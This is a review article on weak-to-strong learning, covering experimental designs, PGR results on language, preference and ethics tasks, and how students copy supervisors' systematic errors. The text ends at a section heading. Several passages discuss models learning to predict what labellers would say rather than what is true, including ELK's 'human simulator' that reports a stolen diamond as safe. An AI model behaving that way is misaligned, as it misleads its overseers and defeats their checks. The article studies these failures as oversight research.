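# Weak-to-Strong Learning of Language Models on Natural-Language Tasks: Why Noisy Supervision Fails to Convey What People Mean

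## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong learning means training a capable language model, called the strong student, on labels from a less capable weak supervisor, which may be a person or a smaller model. Researchers study it because they expect people to become the weak supervisors. As language models take on work that people cannot check, people's labels will be wrong more often, and developers want the models to learn what people meant despite the errors.

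### How people's judgements enter a language model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of unlabelled text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples that suit a particular purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. The target output in each example is its label. A hard label names a single answer, such as "acceptable". A soft label spreads probability over the possible answers, such as 0.7 on "acceptable" and 0.3 on "unacceptable", so it also records how confident the labeller was. With either kind of label, training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label.

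Some qualities people want in a response are hard to demonstrate but easier to judge by comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. It typically gives each response a score and uses the logistic function to turn the difference between two scores into a probability, so a response scoring one point above the other has a predicted 73 percent chance of being preferred. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model it started as.

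All of this depends on the labels being correct. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning treats every target token as correct, and that RLHF treats the human comparisons as perfect. They give two reasons why this approximation will stop being reasonable: some tasks are too complex even for experts to label reliably, and a model may become so capable that experts can no longer find the flaws in its responses or tell which of two responses is better. The standard example is a million-line program, where a human reviewer could not reliably tell whether it follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models already approach and sometimes surpass human performance on complex tasks, which is why the assumption of reliable human supervision breaks down.

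### Two models in place of a person and a model

If people cannot tell which answers are right, they also cannot measure whether a model has learned to give the right ones. In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way around this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their setup, a small model stands in for the person, a larger model stands in for the system that surpasses people, and the researchers already have the correct answers, called the ground truth. They used 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models. Their models all came from the GPT-4 family and covered a ten-million-fold range of pretraining compute.

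The experiment consists of three training runs.

1. The researchers split the labelled data in half and fine-tune the small model on the first half, using ground truth. This produces the weak supervisor. They then have it answer every item in the second half, and its answers, mistakes included, become the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune the large pretrained model on the second half with the weak labels in place of the correct ones. This is the strong student. When they use all the weak labels and the ordinary loss, with no attempt to allow for errors, the procedure is direct training (the papers call it "naive" fine-tuning).
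3. They take the same large pretrained model again, without the student's training, and fine-tune it on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The researchers then test all three models on the same items, none of which were used in training, and score them against ground truth. The student trains only on the supervisor's predicted labels, whether or not they are correct.

The first step splits the data in half so that the supervisor doesn't label items it trained on. Otherwise it could repeat the correct answers it had been given, and its labels would be much more accurate than those it could produce for new items. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues kept related items, such as several questions about one passage, in the same half. The form of the weak labels varies by task. On the language datasets and the reward-model comparisons, the student trained on soft labels, which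 are the supervisor's probabilities, but on chess it trained on the one move that the supervisor rated most likely.

The third run, the ceiling, is needed to tell whether a student scored badly because of errors in the weak labels or because the large model cannot do the task well with any labels. Burns and colleagues informally describe the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows" about the task. That description is slightly too strong, since fine-tuning on a finite set of correct labels need not bring out everything the model knows, but the ceiling is still a sensible comparison.

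Later work has largely kept the design. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues use a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to supervise one with four billion. They test this on chat preferences and on checking mathematics and code, again with separate training data for supervisor and student.

### Performance gap recovered

A raw accuracy figure for the student is hard to interpret without the other two scores. The usual summary is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which gives the student's gain over its supervisor as a share of the gain that correct labels would have brought:

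PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well when trained on weak labels as it would have if trained on correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) provides an example using HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions that ask for the most sensible of four continuations of a short text. The supervisor was Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and the student was Llama2-13B, which has thirteen billion. The supervisor trained on 5,000 correctly labelled questions, then labelled 5,000 others by writing out its answers. The student trained on those answers, while the ceiling model trained on the correct answers to the same questions, so only the labels differed between the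 two.

On 5,000 test questions, the supervisor scored 0.801, the student 0.812 and the ceiling 0.855. Direct training on the supervisor's labels gained 0.011 of the 0.054 that correct labels would have gained, recovering about a fifth of the gap.

The student answered about 55 more questions correctly than its supervisor, and the ceiling model about 270 more. If the student had answered another 25 correctly, which is half a percentage point of accuracy, its PGR would have been 0.30 instead of 0.20. Because PGR is a ratio of two differences, a few test questions can change it a lot when the supervisor and the ceiling have similar accuracy.

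Performance gap recovered (PGR) can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. When Guo and Yang changed the student to Llama3-8B but kept the same supervisor and task, the student scored 0.786, below the supervisor's 0.801, and the PGR was about −0.17. When Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B, the supervisor's score of 0.894 was above the ceiling of 0.891. There was no gap to recover, and they reported no PGR.

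### Why a student can do better than its supervisor

Burns and colleagues use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where a student model outperforms the weaker supervisor whose labels it trained on. They found it in nearly every setting they tried, though its size varied greatly between tasks. The result seems odd at first, because the training data contain the supervisor's mistakes, unmarked, and the loss penalises the student for departing from them.

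The usual explanation distinguishes teaching from elicitation. Teaching gives a model an ability it lacks, while elicitation gets it to use an ability, or report information, that it already has from pretraining. A rough count suggests that the labels in the HellaSwag example mostly elicit. Five thousand choices among four options carry at most 10,000 bits of information, a little over a kilobyte, which is far too little to teach English and everyday common sense. The large model must have acquired nearly all of its competence beforehand, but the labels can still indicate which task to apply it to. Labels that are right four times in five may do that quite well, even though they would be a poor way to teach the ability itself.

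Burns and colleagues make the same argument about the cases that worry them most. A model that can write complicated code, they argue, should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. Researchers call this latent knowledge, meaning knowledge the model gained in pretraining but does not necessarily report. On this view, the supervisor need not understand the code as well as the model does, because the supervisor's labels only have to elicit the relevant part of what the model has learned.

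There is now some direct evidence that a strong model's ability to outperform its weak supervisor comes from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took hundreds of snapshots of two models during pretraining and trained each snapshot on weak labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest snapshots failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones beat them, and the improvement eventually levelled off. The elicitation account predicts this result, but the design somewhat favours it. The experiment froze the pretrained network and trained only a linear layer on top, so a snapshot could succeed only by using features it had already learned in pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the whole network and could in principle build new features.

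*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) shows theoretically how elicitation might reduce the number of labels needed. In its setup, the concept to be learned is a direction in a space of *d* dimensions. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a region of *s* dimensions, and the weak labels only have to locate the direction inside it. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as *s* to the power 3/2 and does not depend on *d*. With *d* at 10,000 and *s* at 100, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is about 1,000 examples, whereas a learner without that pretrained knowledge would need at least 10,000. The proof concerns small two-layer networks and assumes that the pretrained knowledge is in place and that the supervisor is fairly accurate. It shows that weak labels can work by elicitation but does not establish that this happens in GPT-4.

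### What the supervisor meant and what the supervisor would say

Elicitation can go wrong because a capable model may have learned many things in pretraining that fit the same labels, including how the labeller tends to answer.

Suppose a person compares 1,000 pairs of summaries and tries to mark the more accurate one in each pair. She can tell which is more accurate in 850 pairs. In the other 150, the source is too technical for her, so she picks the summary that reads more smoothly, which happens to be the less accurate one. A student model trained on her labels could learn to judge accuracy, as she intended. It would then be right about every pair but agree with only 850 of her labels. The student could instead learn to predict her choices, including her preference for smoother summaries when she can't judge accuracy. It would then agree with all 1,000 labels and score better on the training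 data, even though it would be right about only 85 percent of the pairs.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) drew this distinction before the experiments were run. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, and a "reporter" trained on human-labelled examples to answer questions about what is happening inside. The reporter might be a direct translator, which puts the system's own picture of the vault into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the camera footage. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well. The two give the same answers on every example that people label correctly, so training on those labels favours neither. On examples that people label wrongly, only the human simulator matches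 the labels, so these errors favour the wrong reporter as well as adding noise.

A student trained on soft labels with the ordinary cross-entropy loss minimizes its loss on an item by matching the supervisor's probability exactly. Burns and colleagues observe that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should therefore end in perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. In practice students do better, but this depends on short training, limited data, and the intended concept being easier for them to learn than the supervisor's particular errors. None of these conditions is guaranteed. In its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI describes the central question as whether the strong model will generalize according to the supervisor's "underlying intent" on problems where the supervisor's labels are incomplete or flawed.

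When the supervisor is a small language model, it has intent only in a figurative sense, and the intended concept in these experiments is the task defined by the researchers' ground truth. A human supervisor has intent in the literal sense, and developers hope to elicit human-aligned knowledge from the student, meaning knowledge of what people intend, value or would endorse. A label is only evidence of these things. It records one labeller's answer on one occasion, given the time, attention and expertise she had, and she might withdraw it if someone showed her what she had missed.

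*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a follow-up essay from the same project, gives the example of training a model on questions that people can answer, though less accurately than the model could, in the hope that it learns the concept "truth" and applies it to questions they cannot answer. Questions of fact have a correct answer regardless of what the labeller thought, but a reward model's ground truth is a set of choices that people made. A PGR of 1 on such data would mean that the student predicts those choices as well as a model trained on them directly, even though people might not stand by those choices after a closer look.

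## What direct training on weak labels achieves on language tasks

How well direct training works depends heavily on what the labels are about.

### GPT-4-family models on 22 datasets

Burns and colleagues used language datasets covering reading comprehension, science, common sense, sentiment and ethics, among other things. They turned multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no items by asking separately whether each option was correct. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that guesses scores 50 percent on any dataset.

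Even when the student had many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute than its supervisor, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) across datasets was above 0.2. For the largest students it was often above 0.5. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor, as expected, but it also rose with the size of the student. The second trend is encouraging because it means the same supervisor brought out a larger share of a larger model's ability. On chess puzzles, however, larger students recovered a smaller share under a given supervisor, and the smallest supervisors produced a PGR close to zero.

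Burns and colleagues give two figures for the widest gap between supervisor and student, and they are hard to reconcile. In their introduction, they write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it, but in their detailed results, the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and the largest student is about 0.25. Both figures seem to describe the same pair of models, since both passages also report a PGR of nearly 0.8 with a modified loss. The lower figure is safer to rely on because it is an explicit median for a stated pair.

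A median over 22 datasets can also hide large differences between them. Four of the 22 come from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements, and cover justice, deontology (duties and valid excuses), virtue and utilitarianism. For confidentiality, Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with randomly ordered numbers, so readers cannot tell whether students did better or worse on the moral questions than on, say, the science questions.

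### Preferences between chatbot responses

PGR was much lower for reward models, which predict the reply that a human labeller preferred. It was usually about 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2, even when the supervisor and the student were fairly close in size. For example, if a supervisor agrees with the human choice 60 percent of the time and the ceiling model agrees 70 percent of the time, a PGR of 0.1 puts the student at 61 percent.

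Burns and colleagues trained on the language datasets for up to two passes and used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop, but they trained the reward models for one full pass with no early stopping. This difference explains only a small part of the contrast in results. When they used ground truth to pick the best stopping point, which a real supervisor could not do, the reward models' PGR rose by only about 0.05.

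### Open models on four tasks

The models and the preference data behind these results belong to OpenAI, so other groups used models that anyone can download. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment in 2024 and found that in many cases the student again scored between its supervisor and the strong ceiling. EleutherAI measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which for a yes-or-no task is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" item above a randomly chosen "no" item.

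Guo and Yang report less consistent results. They used HellaSwag, the sentence-completion task described earlier, and three other benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems. The commonsense part of ETHICS contains short first-person stories, and the model must judge whether a typical American would think the narrator acted acceptably. Because the supervisor's labels were written answers, they did not show the student how confident the supervisor was.

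Each cell in the table gives three accuracies in order: supervisor, student after direct training, and strong ceiling.

| Supervisor → student | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 0.801 / 0.812 / 0.855 | 0.404 / 0.444 / 0.509 | 0.790 / 0.672 / 0.842 | 0.058 / 0.062 / 0.074 |
| Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 0.801 / 0.842 / 0.902 | 0.404 / 0.509 / 0.594 | 0.790 / 0.734 / 0.898 | 0.058 / 0.059 / 0.126 |
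| Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.801 / 0.786 / 0.891 | 0.404 / 0.448 / 0.609 | 0.790 / 0.605 / 0.865 | 0.058 / 0.071 / 0.126 |
| Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.894 / 0.866 / 0.891 | 0.579 / 0.588 / 0.609 | 0.894 / 0.669 / 0.865 | 0.116 / 0.092 / 0.126 |

MMLU is the only task on which all four students outperformed their supervisors, with PGRs between 0.22 and 0.55. Mistral-7B reached 51 percent after training on labels from Llama2-7B, which answered only about 40 percent of the questions correctly. On HellaSwag, two students did better than their supervisors and two did worse.

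The GSM8K scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. The prompt format put the number before the explanation, so the models could not work through a problem before answering it. Even the best ceiling was below 13 percent, and a gain from 5.8 to 6.2 percent is only four problems in a thousand.

On ETHICS, every student did worse than its supervisor. Llama2-13B scored 0.672 and Llama3-8B scored 0.605 after training on labels from a supervisor that scored 0.790. Llama3-8B did only about 0.1 better than guessing, which would score about 0.5 on these two-way questions. It scored 0.865 when trained on correct labels for the same stories, so its low score with weak labels was not due to a lack of ability.

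In the last row of the table, Mistral-7B was equally accurate on HellaSwag and ETHICS, at 0.894, so Llama3-8B received labels of about the same quality for both tasks. Llama3-8B scored 0.028 below its supervisor on HellaSwag and 0.225 below it on ETHICS. The rate of label errors therefore cannot explain the difference, but the question format may explain some of it. Wrong labels can be spread over three wrong options on HellaSwag's four-way questions, while on ETHICS's two-way questions every wrong label supports the only wrong answer.

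Copying alone does not explain the fall either, because a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have matched the supervisor's score. Llama3-8B reached only 0.605 under a supervisor at 0.790, so it had learned neither the intended judgement nor the supervisor's version of it. It must have disagreed with the supervisor on at least 18.5 percent of the test stories, and the student was usually wrong when the two disagreed.

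Guo and Yang do not discuss why the students fell below their supervisors on ETHICS. Their remedy, which drops the labels the supervisor was least sure of, lifts three of the four students back above their supervisors with the same amount of training data, so unreliable labels probably caused much of the fall. They report no spread over repeated runs, and some of the variation between pairs could be chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain large falls in all four.

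### Several capabilities at once

These experiments all trained a student on one task at a time, but a real assistant has to learn many skills from the same imperfect labellers. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) tested whether one student can learn several skills together from weak labels, and whether bad labels for one skill harm the others.

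They chose eight datasets, each standing for a capability:

- CREAK, for checking factual claims
- ECQA, for commonsense questions
- e-SNLI, for judging whether one sentence follows from another
- GSM8K, for school mathematics
- MC-TACO, for reasoning about time
- OpenBookQA, for questions that turn on facts
- SciQ, for science questions
- SCAN, for turning commands into sequences of actions

The experiments used Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models. In the main experiments, the supervisors had 0.5, 1.8 or 4 billion parameters and the students had 1.8, 4 or 7 billion. A further experiment went up to a 32-billion-parameter supervisor and a 72-billion-parameter student.

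A student trained on weak labels for all eight tasks did about as well on average as separate students each trained on one. Zhou and colleagues then replaced the mathematics labels with those of a smaller, less accurate supervisor and left the rest alone. The student's scores on the other tasks barely changed, and the same happened when they degraded the labels for ECQA and e-SNLI together. When they removed the data for these tasks, the remaining scores again held up. They conclude that capabilities generalize largely independently of one another.

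With the smallest supervisor, direct training recovered about 30 percent of the gap on average. The share fell slightly as the student grew to seven billion parameters, whereas Burns and colleagues saw it rise with student size on their language datasets. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of improving a model that already performs well. That can only be part of the explanation, because PGR measures a gain relative to how much improvement was possible.

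PGR also varied widely between tasks. Across both direct training and the researchers' own improved method, it was about 0.6 or higher on SciQ, no more than about 0.3 on MC-TACO, and close to zero on SCAN. SCAN uses a small artificial command language that would rarely appear in pretraining data. The larger models learned it well from correct labels, but the small supervisors got most of it wrong, and the students trained on their labels did no better than the supervisors. If weak labels work by eliciting what a model already knows, they should fail on tasks like this.

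Zhou and colleagues also compared the student's and supervisor's answers question by question. The two agreed on most questions, and where they disagreed the student was right more often. The student still got some questions wrong that the supervisor had labelled correctly. Students scored higher when the researchers removed every incorrect label from the training data, and lower when they put the errors back. Training a fresh copy of the model on the student's own answers produced fewer correct answers than the first round of training.

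All eight tasks have checkable answers, and none involves preferences or moral judgement. It is not known whether the independence extends to tasks that do. If it does, learning to report facts well from weak labels does not bring a student any closer to judging what people would approve of.

### Results on newer open models

For tasks with definite answers, later experiments broadly agree with the first ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original datasets. The supervisors had between one and three billion parameters, and the students had between seven and nine billion. The students averaged 75.1 percent before any training and 82.5 percent after training on the supervisors' labels. The supervisors averaged 79.2 percent and the ceiling was 86.3 percent, so the PGR was about 0.46.

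Goel and colleagues used a modified loss that gives weight to the student's own confident answers, so their results are not exactly comparable with direct training. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the trained students answered 71.9 percent correctly. Weak labels with many errors had therefore brought out many of the right answers, even on items where the supervisor failed.

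Wen and colleagues found much less transfer in 2026 with somewhat smaller models. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods, including direct training, on a chat-preference task. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23, so direct training did no better than that. (AI agents working on the same task later found methods that reached 0.97.) However, most of the baseline methods also stayed around 0.2 on the mathematics and code tasks, even though those tasks have definite answers. Wen and colleagues built the mathematics and code tasks so that a model could not succeed by remembering its pretraining data or using surface patterns, which may have removed some of the help that students get on familiar benchmarks.

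The most detailed recent results on preferences come from Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained reward models on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The supervisors were Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and the students were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A student often came close to the ceiling on new items from the dataset it had trained on. This appears to contradict the PGR of 0.1 that Burns and colleagues found on ChatGPT's preference data.

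A student that comes near the ceiling on preferences may have had very little room to improve on its supervisor, because in some of these settings the supervisor was already almost as good as the ceiling model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, a variant of direct training with the Qwen models had a PGR of more than 15, which can only happen when the two scores that define the gap are nearly equal. The gap is usually much wider on factual and reading tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor trailed the 14-billion-parameter ceiling by 10 to 11 percentage points on SciQ and on two reading tasks, BoolQ and CosmosQA.

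The starting models also differ. Burns and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained, while Le and colleagues used Llama models that had already had instruction tuning, which teaches a model to produce the kind of response people ask for. The Llama models may therefore have already learned some of what the weak labels were meant to convey.

The gains also shrank on a different dataset. After direct training on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the Qwen student was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor on new items from the same collection, but only 0.52 points more accurate on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. A student that had learned what people mean by a harmless response should have kept more of its lead.

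### The pattern to explain

Direct training on weak labels transfers well on many factual and reading tasks but poorly on preferences. Its results on moral judgement are unstable. In the one study that reports a moral judgement task separately, students scored between 0.056 and 0.225 below their supervisors.

The first of these findings has the broadest support, from dozens of datasets and several families of models. Its exceptions, such as SCAN and the harder tests of mathematics and code, are mostly tasks where remembered facts are of little use. The finding on preferences rests on fewer experiments, but OpenAI and Anthropic obtained similarly low figures more than two years apart with very different models. The evidence on moral judgement is the thinnest. It comes from one dataset and four pairs of models, and the researchers who ran the experiments offered no explanation for the result.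 Burns and colleagues list the contrast between their language datasets and their reward models among their open questions.

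## How a student comes to copy its supervisor's mistakes

The contrast between tasks may come partly from the kinds of mistakes supervisors make on them. Two supervisors can be wrong equally often and still produce very different students, because a student can learn to reproduce some mistakes but not others. A supervisor's error structure is the pattern of its mistakes.

### Two sets of labels with the same accuracy

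Suppose a random 30 percent of the labels on 1,000 yes-or-no questions are wrong. Nothing about a question then helps predict whether its label is wrong. In any large group of similar questions with the same right answer, about 70 percent of the labels will be correct, and a student that generalizes across the group will learn the majority answer. That answer is wrong about 8 percent of the time in a group of 11 questions, and less than 0.01 percent of the time in a group of 101. With enough data, the student can get nearly every new question right, even though it agrees with only about 70 percent of its training labels.

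Now suppose the 300 wrong labels belong to the 300 longest questions. The rule "give the right answer to short questions and the wrong answer to long ones" fits all 1,000 labels, while always giving the right answer fits only 700, so the length rule has the lower ordinary loss. A student that learns this rule will answer about 70 percent of new questions correctly, and training on more labels of the same kind will only make it learn the rule more precisely.

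Real supervisors usually make both kinds of mistake. If 150 of the errors fall on the longest questions and the other 150 fall at random among the rest, the student can average out the random ones, but it will still learn to get the longest questions wrong, so its accuracy will be near 85 percent.

### Errors that a student can predict

Burns and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on SciQ, the set of science questions. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of a fixed model. The activations for each question form a long list of numbers. Each supervisor probe used only the first part of the list, and its student used that part and more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The supervisors trained on 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled 13,000 others.

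The students did little better than their supervisors. They also agreed with their supervisors considerably more often than the supervisors were right, which means they had learned many of the supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped some of the correct answers until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisors'. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels. Finally, the researchers added random flips to the answers of a probe that used 300 numbers. The student trained on these answers roughly matched the probe's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed the random flips but kept the probe's own mistakes.

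Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of this for a student that is a linear model trained with squared error. In the main case they study, the supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot:

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = error with correct labels + representable part

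The student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. It beats its supervisor only if the part it filters out is larger than the error it would have made with correct labels. In one example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if the supervisor's error consisted of parts of size 4 and 1, and the student's error on correct labels was 2. The student would end at 3 if it inherited the smaller part and at 6 if it inherited the larger. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore does not determine whether a student will improve on it. The exact formula does not carry over to fine-tuning a whole language model, because that is not a linear procedure.

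Burns and colleagues also tested error structure with fine-tuned language models. For each dataset, they compared the labels of a real weak model with five artificial sets that had exactly the same error rate. They made the artificial sets by flipping correct labels on:

- random items
- the items with the longest prompts
- the items with the shortest prompts
- the items that the strong ceiling model was least sure about
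- the items that the ceiling model was most confidently right about

The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these sets. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training. With flips on the longest prompts, it quickly learned the errors. The real weak model's labels fell between these two cases, and the student improved for a while before it began to learn the errors.

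Unlike the sets based on length, the two sets based on the ceiling model's confidence differ in how much the wrong labels conflict with what the large model has learned. Wrong labels on the items the ceiling model is most sure about contradict what the large model has learned best, while wrong labels on the items it is unsure about mostly do not. Human labellers' mistakes would resemble the second set if they struggled with the same items as the model, and the first if they had a firm misconception about a subject the model had learned well.

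In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues put the weak label in the prompt by ending every prompt with a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", where the weak supervisor supplied the word "correct" or "incorrect". A student could match its training labels perfectly by repeating that word. With direct training, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which gives weight to the student's own confident answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The 0.046 figure has a margin of error of 0.108 because the loss still helped on several tasks and did almost nothing on others.

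With the added sentence, the student still had the question and whatever knowledge had produced the earlier gains. It stopped using that knowledge because copying the word gave a lower loss. No real supervisor's judgement is that easy to predict from a prompt, so the test shows the limiting case, in which copying is as easy as possible.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls during training

Most supervisors' errors are harder to learn than a cue like a word in the prompt, so a student tends to learn the intended task first. EleutherAI describes this in terms of Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with some degree of belief in each possible rule and updates it as evidence comes in. The student starts with more belief in the intended task than in the supervisor's habits, because pretraining has made the task more salient (easier to pick out from the student's internal representations).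 But the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's habits, because those habits explain the wrong labels as well as the correct ones.

Evidence of this kind can build up quickly, as the example of the long questions shows. If the labels were right answers with 30 percent random errors, each correct label would have a probability of 0.7 and each wrong one 0.3. Under the length rule, every label has a probability close to 1, so an average label favours that rule by a factor of about 1.84. A learner that began a million times more confident in the right answers would switch to the length rule after about 23 labels. A real student takes much longer, because fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule this closely and few supervisors make such regular mistakes. But if the data keep favouring the length rule, a head start from pretraining can only delay the switch.

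Burns and colleagues saw this happen during training. When the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task usually rose from start to finish. When the student was much stronger, its accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before it had seen all the data once.

When a student's accuracy against ground truth falls within a single pass over the training data, the student is learning how the supervisor tends to answer and carrying those tendencies over to new items. Its predictions of the supervisor's labels may still be improving at the same time. Overfitting in the usual sense, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones, cannot explain this fall, because the student has not yet seen any example twice.

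A small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) produced both kinds of overfitting by changing only the number of weak labels. With 75 labels, the student fitted every label but did about as well as its supervisor on new items. With 2,000, it came to outperform its supervisor. With 20,000, it outperformed the supervisor early on, then got worse as training continued. More labels prevented memorization but also gave the student enough evidence to learn the supervisor's mistakes. The models and data were artificial, so the specific numbers are weak evidence about language models. Yao and colleagues found a similar risk from long training in their own artificial experiments, and they attribute it to the student fitting the supervisor's systematic errors.

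An obvious remedy is to stop training before performance falls. On the language tasks, using ground truth to choose the best stopping point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. On reward modelling, the gain was only about 5 points. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to chance. They are also upper limits on what early stopping could achieve, because a human supervisor would not have the ground truth.

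A supervisor who lacks ground truth could instead hold out some of her own weak labels and stop training when the student agrees with them most. On the language tasks, this did about 10 points worse than stopping by ground truth, so it recovered only around a third of the possible gain. The held-out labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, so a student that is learning those mistakes will look as if it is still improving.

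Li and Cai prove that, for linear students, no amount of unlabelled data solves this problem. They construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different correct answers. Training on one supervisor's labels gives a student whose squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. No procedure that uses only the inputs and the weak labels can tell the two situations apart. Doing so requires some correct labels, though they also show that a small number can be enough when the supervisors can make only certain kinds of errors.

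Stopping early also has a limit, because a briefly trained student compromises between the answers the pretrained model would have given and the weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in a regression setting, that if both are biased, mixing them does not generally lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. The compromise can still be better than either alone, and how much better depends on whether the two are wrong in different ways.

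Stopping training early is only one of several things that might keep a student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier theories by the advantage they attribute to the student. In some, the student can represent more than its supervisor, and in others it trains under stronger or different constraints on the complexity of its solution. These theories can all be right about different cases, but none guarantees that a student will ignore a mistake that is easy to learn.

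### Overfitting to written solutions

When the supervisor writes out its reasoning, a wrong label is a series of steps that leads to a wrong answer. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, studied this case on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote solutions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on them.

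On GSM8K, direct training recovered only 7 percent of the gap, and the student answered 75.2 percent of the problems correctly. Shi and colleagues then had the supervisor solve each problem ten times and kept only the problems it answered consistently enough. The student's score rose to 80.3 percent, almost the strong ceiling. A pair of DeepSeek models with 7 and 67 billion parameters improved from 62.4 to 71.1 percent with the same method.

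The unreliable solutions, not a lack of ability, had evidently held these students back. It is less clear that the students had learned the supervisor's particular mistakes. Shi and colleagues imply this when they write of overfitting, but they do not report how often student and supervisor gave the same wrong answer. Training on muddled solutions could also have made the students generally worse at mathematics. Removing solutions has a drawback too, because those removed tend to be for the harder problems.

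### How often the student agrees with its supervisor

Agreement, the share of test items on which the student and supervisor give the same answer, measures copying more directly. On a yes-or-no task, a perfect student agrees with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must be repeating some of the supervisor's errors.

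Measuring agreement separately on the items the supervisor gets right and the items it gets wrong is more informative than measuring overall agreement. Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no items correctly. Its student gives the same answer on 665 of those 700, and on 180 of the 300 that the supervisor gets wrong, so overall agreement is 84.5 percent. The student has corrected 120 errors and introduced 35 new ones, which raises its accuracy to 78.5 percent, compared with the supervisor's 70 percent. It still copies 60 percent of the supervisor's mistakes.

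Burns and colleagues found high agreement between student and supervisor after direct training on all three kinds of task, often well above the supervisor's accuracy. To their surprise, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially on items the supervisor got wrong. This held even without early stopping, and even though a larger model has more capacity to learn another model's mistakes.

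A large student can lose some of its early accuracy by learning the supervisor's errors and still end up with fewer of them than a small student. The agreement result is therefore compatible with the finding that accuracy falls during training mainly when the student is much stronger than its supervisor. The agreement result compares students of different sizes, while the fall in accuracy is measured against the same student earlier in training.

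Lower agreement is also not always a good sign. On chess puzzles, larger students agreed less with their supervisors but recovered a smaller share of the gap. Disagreement helps only when the student is right, and a supervisor sometimes has knowledge that the student lacks. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, students trained on weak labels correctly answered 42.2 percent of the questions that the weak supervisors got right and the ceiling models got wrong. Some of those correct answers probably depended on knowledge from the supervisors, which a student relying only on its own knowledge would have lost.

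### Whether models would copy people more readily

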